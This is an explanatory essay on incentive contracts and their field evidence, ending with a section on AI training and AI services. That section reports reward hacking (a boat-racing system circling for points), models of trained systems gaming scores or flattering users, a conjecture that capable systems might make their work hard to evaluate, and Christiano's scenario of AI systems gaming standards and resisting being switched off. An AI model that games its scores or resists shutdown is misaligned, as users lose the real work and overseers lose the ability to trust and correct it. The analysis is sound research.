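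Muralidharan and Sundararaman also explain how a bonus might help even if it makes teachers teach worse. Suppose that an hour of good teaching adds 1 unit of learning and an hour of drilling for the test adds 0.5. In the worst case, a bonus makes a teacher work six hours a day and spend all of them drilling, which adds 3 units. Her pupils then learn 50% more than before if she used to teach well for two hours a day, but 40% less if she used to teach well for five. The bonus is also safer where drilling and good teaching are similar, as they may be in India because exams are so central to schooling there. If drilling added 0.9 units an hour, even the pupils of the five-hour teacher would gain.

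Kenyan teachers also had plenty of spare time, which may be why the prizes did no visible harm there. Their pupils gained little because teachers could win the prizes by doing something easier than teaching. The Indian result may not hold in schools whose teachers already work hard. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite two randomised US trials, in New York and Tennessee, in which performance pay had no effect on pupils' results.

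### Appeals to the mission and public recognition

Instead of paying for more of a worker's duties, an employer can try to make the worker care more about all of them. In *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, Yasir Khan (2020) randomly assigned some community health workers in Pakistan to a programme that emphasised the health service's mission and others to a performance bonus. The programme improved work across several duties, while the bonus mainly improved the duty it paid for.

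The two-task example with a motivated agent predicts this result. Besley and Ghatak took motivation as fixed, but Khan's results imply that an employer can raise it among her existing staff. How long the effect lasts matters more here than for a bonus, because workers may respond less to a reminder of why their work is important after hearing it many times.

Recognition can also motivate people where money does not. Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2014), in *No Margin, No Mission?*, recruited hairdressers and barbers in Lusaka, Zambia, to sell female condoms to their customers as protection against HIV. Some received no reward, some a small commission, some a large commission, and some a star for each sale to put on a chart in the salon. The group that received stars sold about twice as many as the other groups, while the commissions made no clear difference.

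The product was heavily subsidised and sold for very little, so even the large commission was a small sum. The trial therefore shows that recognition can motivate more than a small payment, but not that it would motivate more than a substantial one. It also doesn't establish why the stars worked. Customers who see the chart on the wall learn that the hairdresser is helping to prevent disease, and she may value their good opinion, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model of reputation. But the chart also advertises the product and reminds her to mention it. If it hung in a back office where no customer could see it, only the reminder would remain.

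### Who answers the advertisement

Three recruitment trials gave different answers to the question of whether higher pay attracts worse-motivated staff.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, found no conflict between pay and motivation. The Mexican government was hiring people to work on development in poor municipalities, and it randomly varied whether the advertised monthly salary in each place was 5,000 or 3,750 pesos. The higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on intelligence tests and were at least as committed to public service. It also made candidates more likely to accept the job. The researchers did not compare the recruits' later work, so the trial does not show whether the better-paid recruits served the public better.

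Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, studied how expected earnings affected who applied when a charity recruited health promoters in Ugandan villages. The job was new, so nobody knew what it would pay, and she varied what people heard about the likely earnings. When people expected to earn more, more of them applied and the charity filled more posts. But they also took the high earnings as a sign that the work did less for the community, which discouraged those who cared most about helping others. The charity most wanted these people because they stayed longer and performed better.

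Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and Lee (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, advertised a new health job in Zambia by emphasising career prospects in some areas and service to the community in others. The career message attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but the difference was confined to the less able applicants, whom the government didn't hire. The people hired through the career message were more able than those hired through the service message and just as public-spirited. They worked harder, and child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25% relative to areas served by the other recruits.

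The Ugandan result depended on applicants drawing conclusions about an unfamiliar job from its pay, so it does not imply that good pay repels caring people in general. The repairman in Bénabou and Tirole's model similarly infers from a bonus that the machine is rusted. A hospital that raises nurses' pay is unlikely to change what people think nurses do. An employer with a new kind of job might avoid the problem by clearly explaining the job's purpose before mentioning the pay.

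The Zambian trial shows why the average applicant can be a poor measure of a recruitment message. An employer with far more applicants than posts, and a good way of choosing among them, need only consider the best applicants, but the average matters a great deal if she must take almost anyone who applies. This may partly explain why a national recruitment drive and a search for one promoter in a small village had different results, though the trials also differed in what they offered and to whom.

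### Fines and enjoyable tasks

The best-known field evidence for crowding out comes from Gneezy and Rustichini (2000). *A Fine Is a Price* studied parents who collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, about three dollars, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. In the centres with the fine, the number of late parents rose to about twice its earlier level. When the centres abolished the fine after about three months, lateness stayed at the higher level.

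"A Fine Is a Price" offers one explanation, that parents who used to feel guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now felt they were paying for her time. But if the fine had been only a price, abolishing it would have made lateness free, and parents should have come even later or gone back to feeling guilty. Lateness instead stayed at its higher level, which suggests that parents had learned something. They may have worried at first that the centre would refuse to keep their child, then learned from the three-dollar fine that the worst consequence was mild. Or they may have seen how many other parents came late and stopped thinking of it as wrong. A theory based only on reputation explains the result less well, because punctuality should have earned parents full credit again once the fine was gone.

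The study covered only ten centres, and the fine was very small. Unlike most contracts in this literature, the fine involved no moral hazard, because the centres could see exactly when each parent arrived. A large enough fine would presumably have worked. The closest parallel is the experiment in which students answered fewer questions when paid three cents for each. Both show that a small payment or penalty can replace a stronger motive.

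The other branch of the evidence, which suggests that paying people for enjoyable tasks reduces their interest in them, has held up less well outside the laboratory. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022), in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, argued that earlier tests had not excluded other reasons for a drop in effort when payment stops. They designed a field test to address these problems and did not find the undermining that the theory predicts. This single test does not overturn a hundred laboratory experiments, but its setting was closer to a job, and it measured performance rather than what people chose to do in their free time.

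The Indian bonuses are relevant to the same question because teaching is a standard example of work that people do partly for its own sake. If performance pay had destroyed the teachers' motivation, absence should have risen and pupils should have done worse in the subjects that earned no bonus. Neither happened in five years. Muralidharan suggests that a fair and open bonus scheme may even raise motivation where effort otherwise makes no difference to a teacher's career, and 85% of the teachers surveyed liked the idea of performance pay. However, these results describe teachers who were still receiving bonuses, and crowding out may appear only when the bonuses stop. The lottery that ended the bonuses in half of the schools after three years made it possible to test this. If the bonuses had damaged motivation, pupils in those schools should afterwards have learned less each year than pupils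 whose teachers had never been offered one.

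## Evidence from workplace records

Workplace records show which contracts firms choose for themselves, whereas in a trial the researchers assign them. Researchers can use billing or test data to track thousands of people for years. The records can also reveal cheating, which people would avoid in front of a researcher.

The weakness of workplace records is that contracts aren't assigned at random, because firms pick terms to suit the job and workers pick jobs whose terms suit them. If salespeople on commission sell more, the commission may have made them work harder, or it may have attracted people who were already good at selling. Records are most informative when the terms change and researchers can compare the same people before and after.

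### Employees, representatives and franchisees

The multitask model predicts that a firm will use its own employees when their work is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence for this includes a 1984 study of the electronics industry by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein. The study found that firms tended to sell through their own employees, rather than independent representatives, when some aspects of a representative's performance were hard to measure.

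Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can explain this finding in two ways. A salaried employee has no commission to draw him away from unmeasured work. An employer can also forbid her staff to sell other firms' products, which matters more if she can't reward them accurately for selling hers. The finding doesn't show which reason mattered more to the firms. Causation may also run the other way, since a firm that pays salaries has less need to work out who sold what.

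Similar doubts apply to comparisons between franchisees, who have strong incentives, and the salaried managers of a chain's own outlets. A franchisee must put up money and accept risk, so the two groups probably differ in wealth and temperament. The chain may also prefer to own the outlets it can easily inspect and franchise the remote ones. In that case, the strong incentives would substitute for supervision, which the one-task model leaves out.

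### Riskier jobs, stronger incentives

Under the one-task formula, b = 1/(1 + rcs²), the bonus rate falls as output gets noisier. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-off between Risk and Incentives*, reported that tests of this prediction against real contracts had found little support for it. If anything, the data suggested that incentives were stronger where uncertainty was greater.

His explanation is that uncertainty affects who makes the decisions. In a stable business, the firm knows what its workers should be doing, so it can give orders and check that they follow them. In an uncertain one, it knows less about what they should be doing, so it leaves the choice to them and pays for output to give them a reason to choose well.

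Suppose only one of several activities is useful each week, and the worker knows which. The firm can watch him and pay a flat wage for following orders, but it may order the wrong activity. If c = 1 and each unit of effort on the useful activity produces one unit of output, the highest surplus under orders is half the square of the probability that the firm chooses correctly. If the firm instead lets him decide and pays the best bonus, the surplus is 1/(2(1 + rs²)). The table uses r = 2.

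| Business | Chance the firm orders the right activity | Noise in output, s² | Surplus with orders | Surplus with delegation | Bonus rate the firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Unsettled | 0.5 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Very unsettled | 0.3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A researcher comparing the settled business with the other two would find stronger incentives where risk is higher. But the trade-off between risk and incentives still holds among firms that delegate, where the noisier business pays the lower bonus. The researcher would have to compare jobs with the same discretion to detect it in records.

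In *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, Corgnet and Hernán-González used a simulated workplace in a laboratory to hold the job constant while varying how noisily effort translated into output. Principals facing more noise raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay, as the theory predicts. But agents produced substantially more in the noisy setting despite their weaker incentives, which the one-task model can't explain.

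The pattern in the records may have causes other than delegation. Less cautious people may take the riskier jobs. For a worker with r = 0.5 in a job with s² = 1, the best bonus rate is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a more cautious worker (r = 2) in a job with half the variance. Prendergast himself offered another explanation in *Uncertainty and incentives* (2002), based partly on supervisors who let their feelings about subordinates bias their appraisals. The records therefore don't refute the idea that risk makes incentives expensive, but they show that risk alone predicts poorly which jobs carry performance pay.

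### Doctors who chose a new contract

Before 1999, most specialist doctors in Quebec earned a fee for each service and nothing for teaching or administration. The government then offered many of them a mixed contract. It paid 300 Canadian dollars for each half-day of 3.5 hours in hospital, whether they saw patients, taught or did administration, plus a reduced fee per service that averaged 41% of the old one. For a doctor who had been billing 100 dollars an hour, the cost of an hour of teaching fell from 100 dollars in lost fees to 41, because the half-day payment continued while the doctor taught.

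*Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives* (Dumont, Fortin and colleagues, 2008) compared 423 specialists who switched to a new contract with 1,697 who kept the old one. Hospital departments could adopt the new contract only by unanimous vote. The specialists who switched already billed 15% less per year than the others before the reform, and they billed 19% less in 2000, after it. Low billers had less to lose from a cut in fees. Most of the gap therefore reflected who chose the contract, so the researchers had to estimate the contract's effect from changes in each doctor's own work.

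| Outcome | Estimated effect of switching |
|---|---|
| Volume of billed services | −6.2% |
| Hours spent seeing patients | −2.6% |
| Time per service | +3.6% |
| Hours of teaching and administration | +7.9% |
| Hours of research | −14.7% |
| Income | +8.1% |

Doctors did less of the work that now paid less and more of the work that had previously been unpaid. They also did less research, which neither contract paid for. The multitask model would predict this if teaching and research compete for the same hours. The government paid more for fewer services, and the doctors worked about an hour less each week.

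As a check, Dumont and colleagues tested for an effect as if the reform had happened in 1998 and found none, so the two groups were probably not already following different trends. The rise in time per service is less certain because it disappeared when they used general practitioners as the comparison group, although general practitioners' working hours had been following a different trend before the reform.

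The government aimed partly to improve care, and Dumont and colleagues used time per service as a rough measure of quality. They acknowledged that it could include time between patients and did not measure health. Echevin, Fortin and Houndetoungan (2023), in *Healthcare Quality by Specialists Under a Mixed Compensation System*, later studied 320,441 patients between 1996 and 2016. In departments that adopted the mixed contract, patients stayed in hospital about three quarters of a day longer. Their risk of returning within 30 days rose by 17.8%, and their risk of dying at home within a year of discharge rose by 6.2%. The risk of dying in hospital did not change significantly.

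These results undermine the hope that doctors would trade quantity for quality. Lower fees may have discouraged useful services as well as needless ones. In the multitask model, cutting the bonus on measured work improves unmeasured work only if the two are substitutes. If a doctor who does more procedures also gives better care, the cut harms both. Alternatively, the new contract may have led departments to take sicker patients, since difficult cases now cost them less in lost fees. Echevin and colleagues adjusted some of their estimates for patients' other illnesses, but hospital records don't include everything a doctor notices about a patient.

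### Cheating in Chicago's classrooms

In a footnote to their 1991 paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom mentioned a South Carolina teacher who had given her pupils answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) tried to measure how common such cheating was. They had every answer that Chicago pupils gave on the city's annual multiple-choice tests from 1993 to 2000, and looked for two signs of cheating by teachers or administrators.

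One sign of teacher cheating was a large rise in a class's test scores that vanished the next year. Each class's gain gets a rank from 0 to 1 against all other classes. The cheating indicator is the square of this year's rank plus the square of one minus next year's rank. A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next gets 1.71 out of 2. A good teacher's class that ranks 0.95 and then an ordinary 0.50 gets only 1.15.

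The other sign was an odd pattern of answers. If a teacher corrects the same block of questions on many answer sheets, the class will share a run of identical answers that those pupils were unlikely to give. Its answers will also be unusually alike on some questions but not others, and pupils may get hard questions right while missing easy ones.

Suspicious answers and a sudden rise and fall in scores can each occur by chance, but in honest classrooms the two should be only weakly related. This was the case across the three quarters of classrooms with the least suspicious answers. Among those with the most suspicious answers, the share with a sudden rise and fall in scores was far higher than this weak relationship implied. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating, which they estimated occurred on at least one of four tests in 4–5% of classrooms each year.

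This is probably an underestimate. When the researchers altered real answer sheets to imitate a teacher correcting six answers for half the class, their method caught fewer than 60% of cases. It also did not count staff filling in questions that pupils had left blank, which seems to have been common. False alarms were rare, and the method found no cheating in imaginary classes of randomly chosen pupils.

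In 2002 the school system let the researchers retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table gives average gains since the previous spring, in points on the test's scale. The citywide average gain on the official test was 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in maths.

| Classrooms | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
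|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains only | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

On the retest, gains fell to about the citywide average in the classes of teachers who appeared to have cheated, but stayed well above it in the classes of teachers who appeared to be good. Pupils in the middle row had learned about half as much as usual, yet their classes looked slightly better than average in the official results. A principal who relied on those results would have missed some of the worst teaching in the city.

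Cheating also rose with the incentive to cheat. From 1996 Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and began holding back children in certain grades who scored below a minimum. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, one policy raised the rate of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65, from a base of 1.1%. Classrooms one standard deviation above average, which faced little risk from either policy, showed no significant change. This comparison is more convincing than the overall rate, because any general trend in the city's schools should have affected both groups.

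Neither policy directly changed teachers' pay, and the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation in those years. Even so, cheating rose by a large amount relative to its base rate. It also depended on how easy it was to cheat. Cheating was much less likely in classes that combined two grades, and therefore took two different tests, and more likely when teachers tested their own pupils. Jacob and Levitt thought proper test security could prevent most such cheating fairly cheaply. The Indian bonus trial already had such a safeguard, because outside examiners ran the tests.

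### Choosing when to report a result

An agent who controls when a result counts can also improve his measured performance without falsifying anything. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, the American government judged local training agencies partly on whether their trainees found work. The agencies had some freedom over when to record a trainee as having finished, and so over which year's figures included him.

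Suppose an agency wins an award if 60% of the trainees it reports in a year have jobs. So far it has reported 50, of whom 33 are working, and another ten have finished their courses without finding work. It can report five of the ten this year, which lowers its rate to exactly 60%, and the other five next year. If only 20 of the 50 were working, the award would be out of reach, and the agency would do better to report all ten now so that none count against it next year. The salesperson with a monthly target delays her sales for the same reason.

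Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that agencies harmed the training programme's true goal when they changed the dates. They tested whether the practice was merely an accounting trick, which would have wasted some government award money without harming trainees, or took time and other resources away from productive work.

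Most gaming is harder to detect than a conveniently chosen date. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke proposed looking for its effects by comparing how closely a measure tracks the organisation's true goal before and after the measure is rewarded. A fall in the correlation suggests that people have found ways to raise the measure without serving the goal. Their data from a public organisation fitted this pattern, which Baker's account of school tests would also predict.

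The test can indicate gaming where there is none. Suppose value and the measure each equal effort plus independent noise with a variance of 1. If effort varies between agencies with a variance of 4, the correlation between value and the measure is 0.8. A bonus that makes the agencies exerting the least effort work nearly as hard as the rest might cut the variance of effort to 1. The correlation would then fall to 0.5, although no agency had gamed the measure. To distinguish this from gaming, a researcher would also have to check whether the true goal had improved.

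## Contract theory applied to AI systems

Discussions of AI apply contract theory to two relationships. In one, a developer trains an AI system by rewarding some of its behaviour. In the other, a customer pays a company for work that the company's AI system does. The economic models only partly fit the developer's problem, but they fit the customer's with little change because a company wants money, bears its own costs and can turn work down.

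### A reward as an incomplete contract

In reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function that scores what the system does, and an algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, and hardly any real contract does. For example, an agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

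In one example from AI, OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle around the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found that most of the reasons for gaps in contracts have a parallel in reward design. The designer can't think of everything, and thinking of more takes time and money. She can't put some of what she wants into terms that a court or a learning algorithm can use. She may also leave gaps on purpose because she expects to revise the terms once she knows more. They concluded that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that researchers should look for the best imperfect reward, as economists look for the best imperfect contract.

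Human contracts work despite their gaps because law, custom and common sense fill them. For example, a contract for peas doesn't need to say that they should be edible. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A complete contract for such a model would need the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and answer. A model trained on human writing starts with much more of this background than the boat-racing system had. But a system that has information about people's dislike of rotten peas can still deliver them if its score doesn't penalise doing so.

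### What carries over to training

| In the contract models | In training |
|---|---|
| Performance measure | A score from human raters, an automatic test or a reward model (a second AI system that predicts raters' judgements) |
| Limited effort | Limited computation |
| Unmeasured task | Any quality the score misses |
| Cost of effort | Often a penalty that the developer sets |
| Dislike of risk | No counterpart |
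| Right to refuse the job | No counterpart |
| Bonus paid out of the principal's pocket | A number that costs the developer nothing to award |

Because a training reward costs nothing, two of the reasons for weak incentives don't apply to an AI developer. The principal in the one-task model keeps the bonus rate b low to spare the agent risk, and Besley and Ghatak's principal keeps it low to save money. With no risk aversion, the one-task formula gives b = 1 however noisy the measure is. Noise can still slow training, but random errors tend to average out over many examples. Systematic errors don't, so the developer still faces the problems described by Holmstrom and Milgrom and by Baker, in which a strong incentive on a flawed measure misdirects effort.

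Because an AI system can't refuse its contract, there is also one less check on bad incentive schemes. In Baker's model, the firm's wages have to cover the effort a researcher wastes on worthless patents. A developer who rewards the wrong thing pays for some computation, but doesn't have to compensate the system for wasted effort or risk its resignation.

A wage gives a worker a reason to act, which he weighs against his other reasons and which disappears when the pay stops. A training algorithm uses an AI system's score to change its internal parameters, without giving it anything it could spend or save. The change makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and remains after the scoring ends. Training therefore combines the roles of hiring and pay, because it both forms the agent's motivation and rewards its behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought this a critical difference from human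 contracts. People bring their own wants to a job, while a designer sets an AI system's goal, so in principle the designer and the system share it. They come into conflict when the reward the designer wrote differs from what she meant, because the system then does well by its own standard at her expense.

A developer could in principle train an agent to have mission motivation, but in practice she has to train it with imperfect scores. Wherever the raters judge correctly, a system that has learned to please them will score the same as one that has learned to serve the user, so she can't tell from the scores which of them she has trained.

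### Why a developer might exaggerate

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) express the comparison as a mathematical problem that can be solved. The principal is whoever provides the reward model, the agent is the language model, and the contract is the reward for each answer. They replace the cost of effort with a common training penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With this penalty, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

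Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1. If the developer uses those values as rewards, the neutral answer's share rises to only 23%, and the user gets 1.23 on average. Rewards of 0 and 3 would raise its share to 69% and the user's average to 1.69.

An employer usually does best to pay less than the full value of the work, but the developer does better by overstating the user's preference, because she doesn't have to pay for the reward. However, large rewards push the model far from its original behaviour, where it may score well with incoherent answers. Wang and colleagues therefore cap the reward at a limit, B, which they compare to the limits on pay in human contracts. They prove that the best capped reward gives B to every answer the user values above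 a certain threshold and nothing to every answer below it. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up with, which is 1.69 in the example.

In a test on methods that steer a trained model as it generates text, GPT-4 judged the results from a version of the scheme to be as good as or better than those of competing methods in over 66% of comparisons. The proof assumes that the developer has measured the user's preferences correctly. If the measurements contain errors, a threshold also exaggerates those errors.

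### What an unscored quality loses

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a system that divides limited resources among the things its designer cares about, but whose reward includes only some of them. If the system fully optimizes this reward, it drives everything the reward omits to its lowest possible level, just as the home contractor with a bonus for speed takes as little care as possible. The lower that level is, the greater the damage, and if an omitted attribute can drop far enough, the value to the designer falls below any given level.

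Reward and true value eventually diverge as the system shifts more resources to whatever the reward measures, so stopping before that point may help. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that discuss limiting how hard a system optimises to reduce the risk from a misspecified objective.

A trained system may not pursue its score alone. Wang and Huang (2026) allow for this in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, which uses a version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. A share L of the system's behaviour follows the score, and 1 − L follows the principal's goal. The system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, only some of which are scored. Wang and Huang prove that the unscored qualities never get more effort than in the first-best, and that the overall division of effort is wrong, which lowers value.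 They call reward hacking a structural equilibrium and say it arises whatever training method the developer uses.

The proof doesn't say how large the loss is, but an example can. Take two qualities that are equally valuable, and let effort of e on either produce 2√e of it. The system has one unit of effort in total. The score covers the first quality at its true weight of 1, so that quality keeps a weight of 1 in the system's behaviour, and the second has a weight of 1 − L. The system equalises the weighted return on each, which gives

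e2/e1 = (1 − L)²

| Share following the score, L | Effort on the unscored quality | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 23% |
| 1 | 0 | 29% |

The loss is inevitable whenever L is above zero, but at L = 0.1 a user would be unlikely to notice it. Moving a little effort away from the best division barely reduces value, because near that division extra effort on either quality adds about the same amount. How serious reward hacking is depends on L and on how the qualities combine, so its inevitability is little evidence that it is serious. If each quality were essential, so that value was 2√(e1e2), the division of effort in the L = 0.9 row would lose 80% of the value instead of 23%.

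Wang and Huang suggest estimating L by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation. They take L as given in their proofs but expect that training can lower it over time. A developer instils the goal largely through scores, so how far L falls probably depends on how good the scores are.

The result also needs a stronger assumption than the "finite evaluation" in the title. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score covers only one dimension of quality, however sophisticated the evaluator. Gibbons's angle shows why this doesn't follow. A single number that rises with each quality in proportion to its value points in exactly the right direction, and a system that follows it completely reaches the first-best. Distortion arises when a score ignores some qualities or weights them wrongly. Real scores surely do both, but these flaws don't come from using a single number, and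 a developer can work on them.

### Predicting where the effort goes

Developers can examine a reward model much more closely than an employer can examine a supervisor's judgement. They can calculate how much the reward changes when an answer becomes longer, more polite or more accurate. Wang and Huang use these calculations to build an index for each quality, equal to its weight in the system's behaviour divided by its true weight. If a reward model is trained on raters who like flattery, for instance, the index will be higher for user satisfaction than for accuracy, which predicts that the system will flatter users.

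The ranking is useful, but they are wrong to claim that a scored quality gets too little effort if its index is below 1. Suppose that in the two-quality example the score gives the first quality only half its true weight, and L is 0.5. The index is then 0.75 for the scored quality and 0.5 for the unscored one, so the scored quality gets 0.69 of the effort, well above its first-best share of 0.5. Whether a quality gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities, not with 1.

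The index also covers only the qualities somebody has listed. A designer who never thought of the boat going in circles would not have listed "finishes the race".

### More tools and fewer checks

AI systems increasingly act through tools, such as a web browser, a calendar or a program that runs code. Wang and Huang argue that each added tool makes evaluation harder, because the developer has to check how it works with all the others. If one in five pairs of tools interact, and each tool and each interacting pair adds one quality to check, then ten tools involve 19 qualities, 100 involve 1,090 and 1,000 involve about 101,000. A developer who can check only two qualities per tool can check all of them with ten tools, 18% with 100 and 2% with 1,000.

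This part of the argument is sound as long as spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs. Wang and Huang then claim that the distortion must grow as coverage falls, citing their first result. But this step is unproven, because that result compares a system with the first-best, not one level of coverage with another.

The claim can be false in their own model. The table shows an example with 100 equally valuable qualities and L = 0.5. The middle column assumes that the score gives each quality it covers its true weight. The last column assumes that the developer scales the score up to keep its total weight at 100.

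| Qualities scored, out of 100 | Loss with true weights | Loss with total weight fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 5% | 11% |
| 10 | 4% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 80% |

With true weights, a score that covers one quality in 100 does almost no harm. It draws some effort to that quality but doesn't favor any of the other 99 over the rest. With the total weight fixed, the single scored quality has 100 times its true weight and receives nearly all the effort. The last column is probably closer to practice, since a developer who trains hard on a narrow score applies it at full strength whatever it omits. Wang and Huang's conclusion may therefore be right for many systems, but it needs an assumption about the strength of the score that they don't state. They propose testing the conclusion by giving the same language model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody scores.

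They also claim that better coverage and a better-internalised goal are complements, meaning that each makes the other more worthwhile. They offer an intuition instead of a proof, and their inequality implies the opposite. If the benefit of coverage rises with L, a developer who lowers L has less to gain from coverage. A system with L = 0 does the right thing whatever the score leaves out. Working on both may still make sense, since neither is likely to be perfect, but the inequality doesn't show that they are complements.

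Wang and Huang conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, a system might gain more by making its work hard to evaluate than by improving it, and that a more capable system could then leave the principal worse off.

### What the agency literature says about AI risk

Economists sometimes measure an agency problem by the agent's rent, which is what he gets beyond the least he would have accepted. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson criticised a scenario put forward by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which influence-seeking AI systems game whatever standards people apply to them, until an automated company takes the money and runs, or an automated police force resists being switched off. Hanson argued that this fear doesn't fit the economic literature on agency problems, in which failures are usually limited.

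In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, Stuart Armstrong objected that human agents also betray their principals when they can escape punishment. He argued that the reassuring results depend on courts, rivals and other institutions that restrain the agent, and that nobody can count on these to restrain a powerful AI system.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario needed extreme rents. He said it didn't, because the systems would earn ordinary rents for years and the main loss would come later, when they used their accumulated influence. Agency models can estimate a rent, but they don't cover what the agent does with it. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature neither supports the scenario nor counts against it. They added that its models rarely feature an agent more intelligent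 than the principal, and that small changes in assumptions often change the results. In a comment on their essay, Hanson said he had claimed only that the burden of argument lies with people who think AI will be radically different.

This seems a fair assessment of the existing models, though new ones might show something different. Another commenter asked why hidden effort should give the agent any rent. In the one-task model it doesn't, because the principal can lower the salary until the agent only just accepts. Besley and Ghatak's agent earns a rent because his pay can't fall below a floor. If he has no intrinsic motivation, the pay floor is zero and success is worth 0.4, his payoff is 0.02, half of the principal's, even though he would have accepted zero. Whether an AI system could earn a rent therefore depends on who bargains for it, what limits the payments, and how well anyone can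 monitor it.

The commenters also disagreed about what the contract is. If it is a legal agreement with an AI system, enforcing it could be a serious problem. If it is a metaphor for the motivation a developer gives the system, no court has to enforce it, but the system may have acquired a different motivation from the one the developer intended.

### Buying work by the token

AI providers commonly charge by the token, a short piece of text, or sell subscriptions. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out in *Teaming Up with AI* that both pricing methods create moral hazard, because the customer often can't see how much computation the job needed or which language model did it.

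Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens, and a million tokens cost it $4 on its best model and $1 on a cheaper one. It earns $6 on a million-token job with the best model and $9 with the cheaper one, or $13.50 if the cheaper model pads the work to 1.5 million tokens. Under a subscription, the customer has already paid, so every token reduces the provider's profit and the provider gains by cutting the work short. Per-token pricing therefore rewards using more tokens and a subscription rewards using fewer, but both favour the cheaper model.

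A customer who chooses a named model and pays its listed price has some protection, but the problem is worse when the provider's software chooses the model for each request. Competition and reputation also restrain providers, as they restrain the employer in Baker and colleagues' paper, if customers can eventually tell good work from bad.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen go further and suggest treating the AI system itself as an agent that maximises money, partly because it may absorb its provider's goals in training. They cite a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on complex tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes, which let the system decide how long to think and set its default effort at a middle level. These changes are consistent with a company saving on computation, though they were also meant to make answers faster.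 They are not evidence that the system itself maximises money. Whether the company or the system has the financial motive may not matter to a customer, who gets the same work either way, but it matters to anyone hoping to influence the system by offering it a bonus.

### The share that makes a provider switch models

A customer could instead pay for results. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) work out the best such contract when the provider chooses the language model and the number of tokens, and the customer sees only how accurate the work is. The customer pays the provider a share b of the work's value.

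If the provider spends e tokens, accuracy is

M(1 − exp(−ke))

where M is the best accuracy the language model can reach and k measures how quickly it gets there. Each extra token helps less than the one before. A token costs the provider c, and each point of accuracy is worth 1 to the customer, so the provider's profit is bM(1 − exp(−ke)) − ce.

The provider stops when another token would bring in only what it costs, which is when bMk·exp(−ke) = c. Writing τ for c/(Mk), this gives

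e = ln(b/τ)/k

and accuracy of M(1 − τ/b). If b is below τ, even the first token costs more than it earns, and the provider does nothing. The customer keeps (1 − b)M(1 − τ/b). Raising b gets her better work but leaves her a smaller share of it, and the best compromise is

b = √τ

A provider with two language models compares the profit from each, M(b − τ − τ·ln(b/τ)). Suppose the cheaper model has M = 50 and costs 0.01 per token, the stronger model has M = 80 and costs 0.036 per token, and k is 0.005 for both. Then τ is 0.04 for the cheaper model and 0.09 for the stronger one, and the provider switches to the stronger model when b reaches about 0.36.

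| Provider's share, b | Model used | Tokens | Accuracy | Customer keeps | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Cheap | 322 | 40 | 32.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.30 | Cheap | 403 | 43 | 30.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.36 | Strong | 277 | 60 | 38.4 | 11.6 |
| 0.50 | Strong | 343 | 66 | 32.8 | 20.5 |

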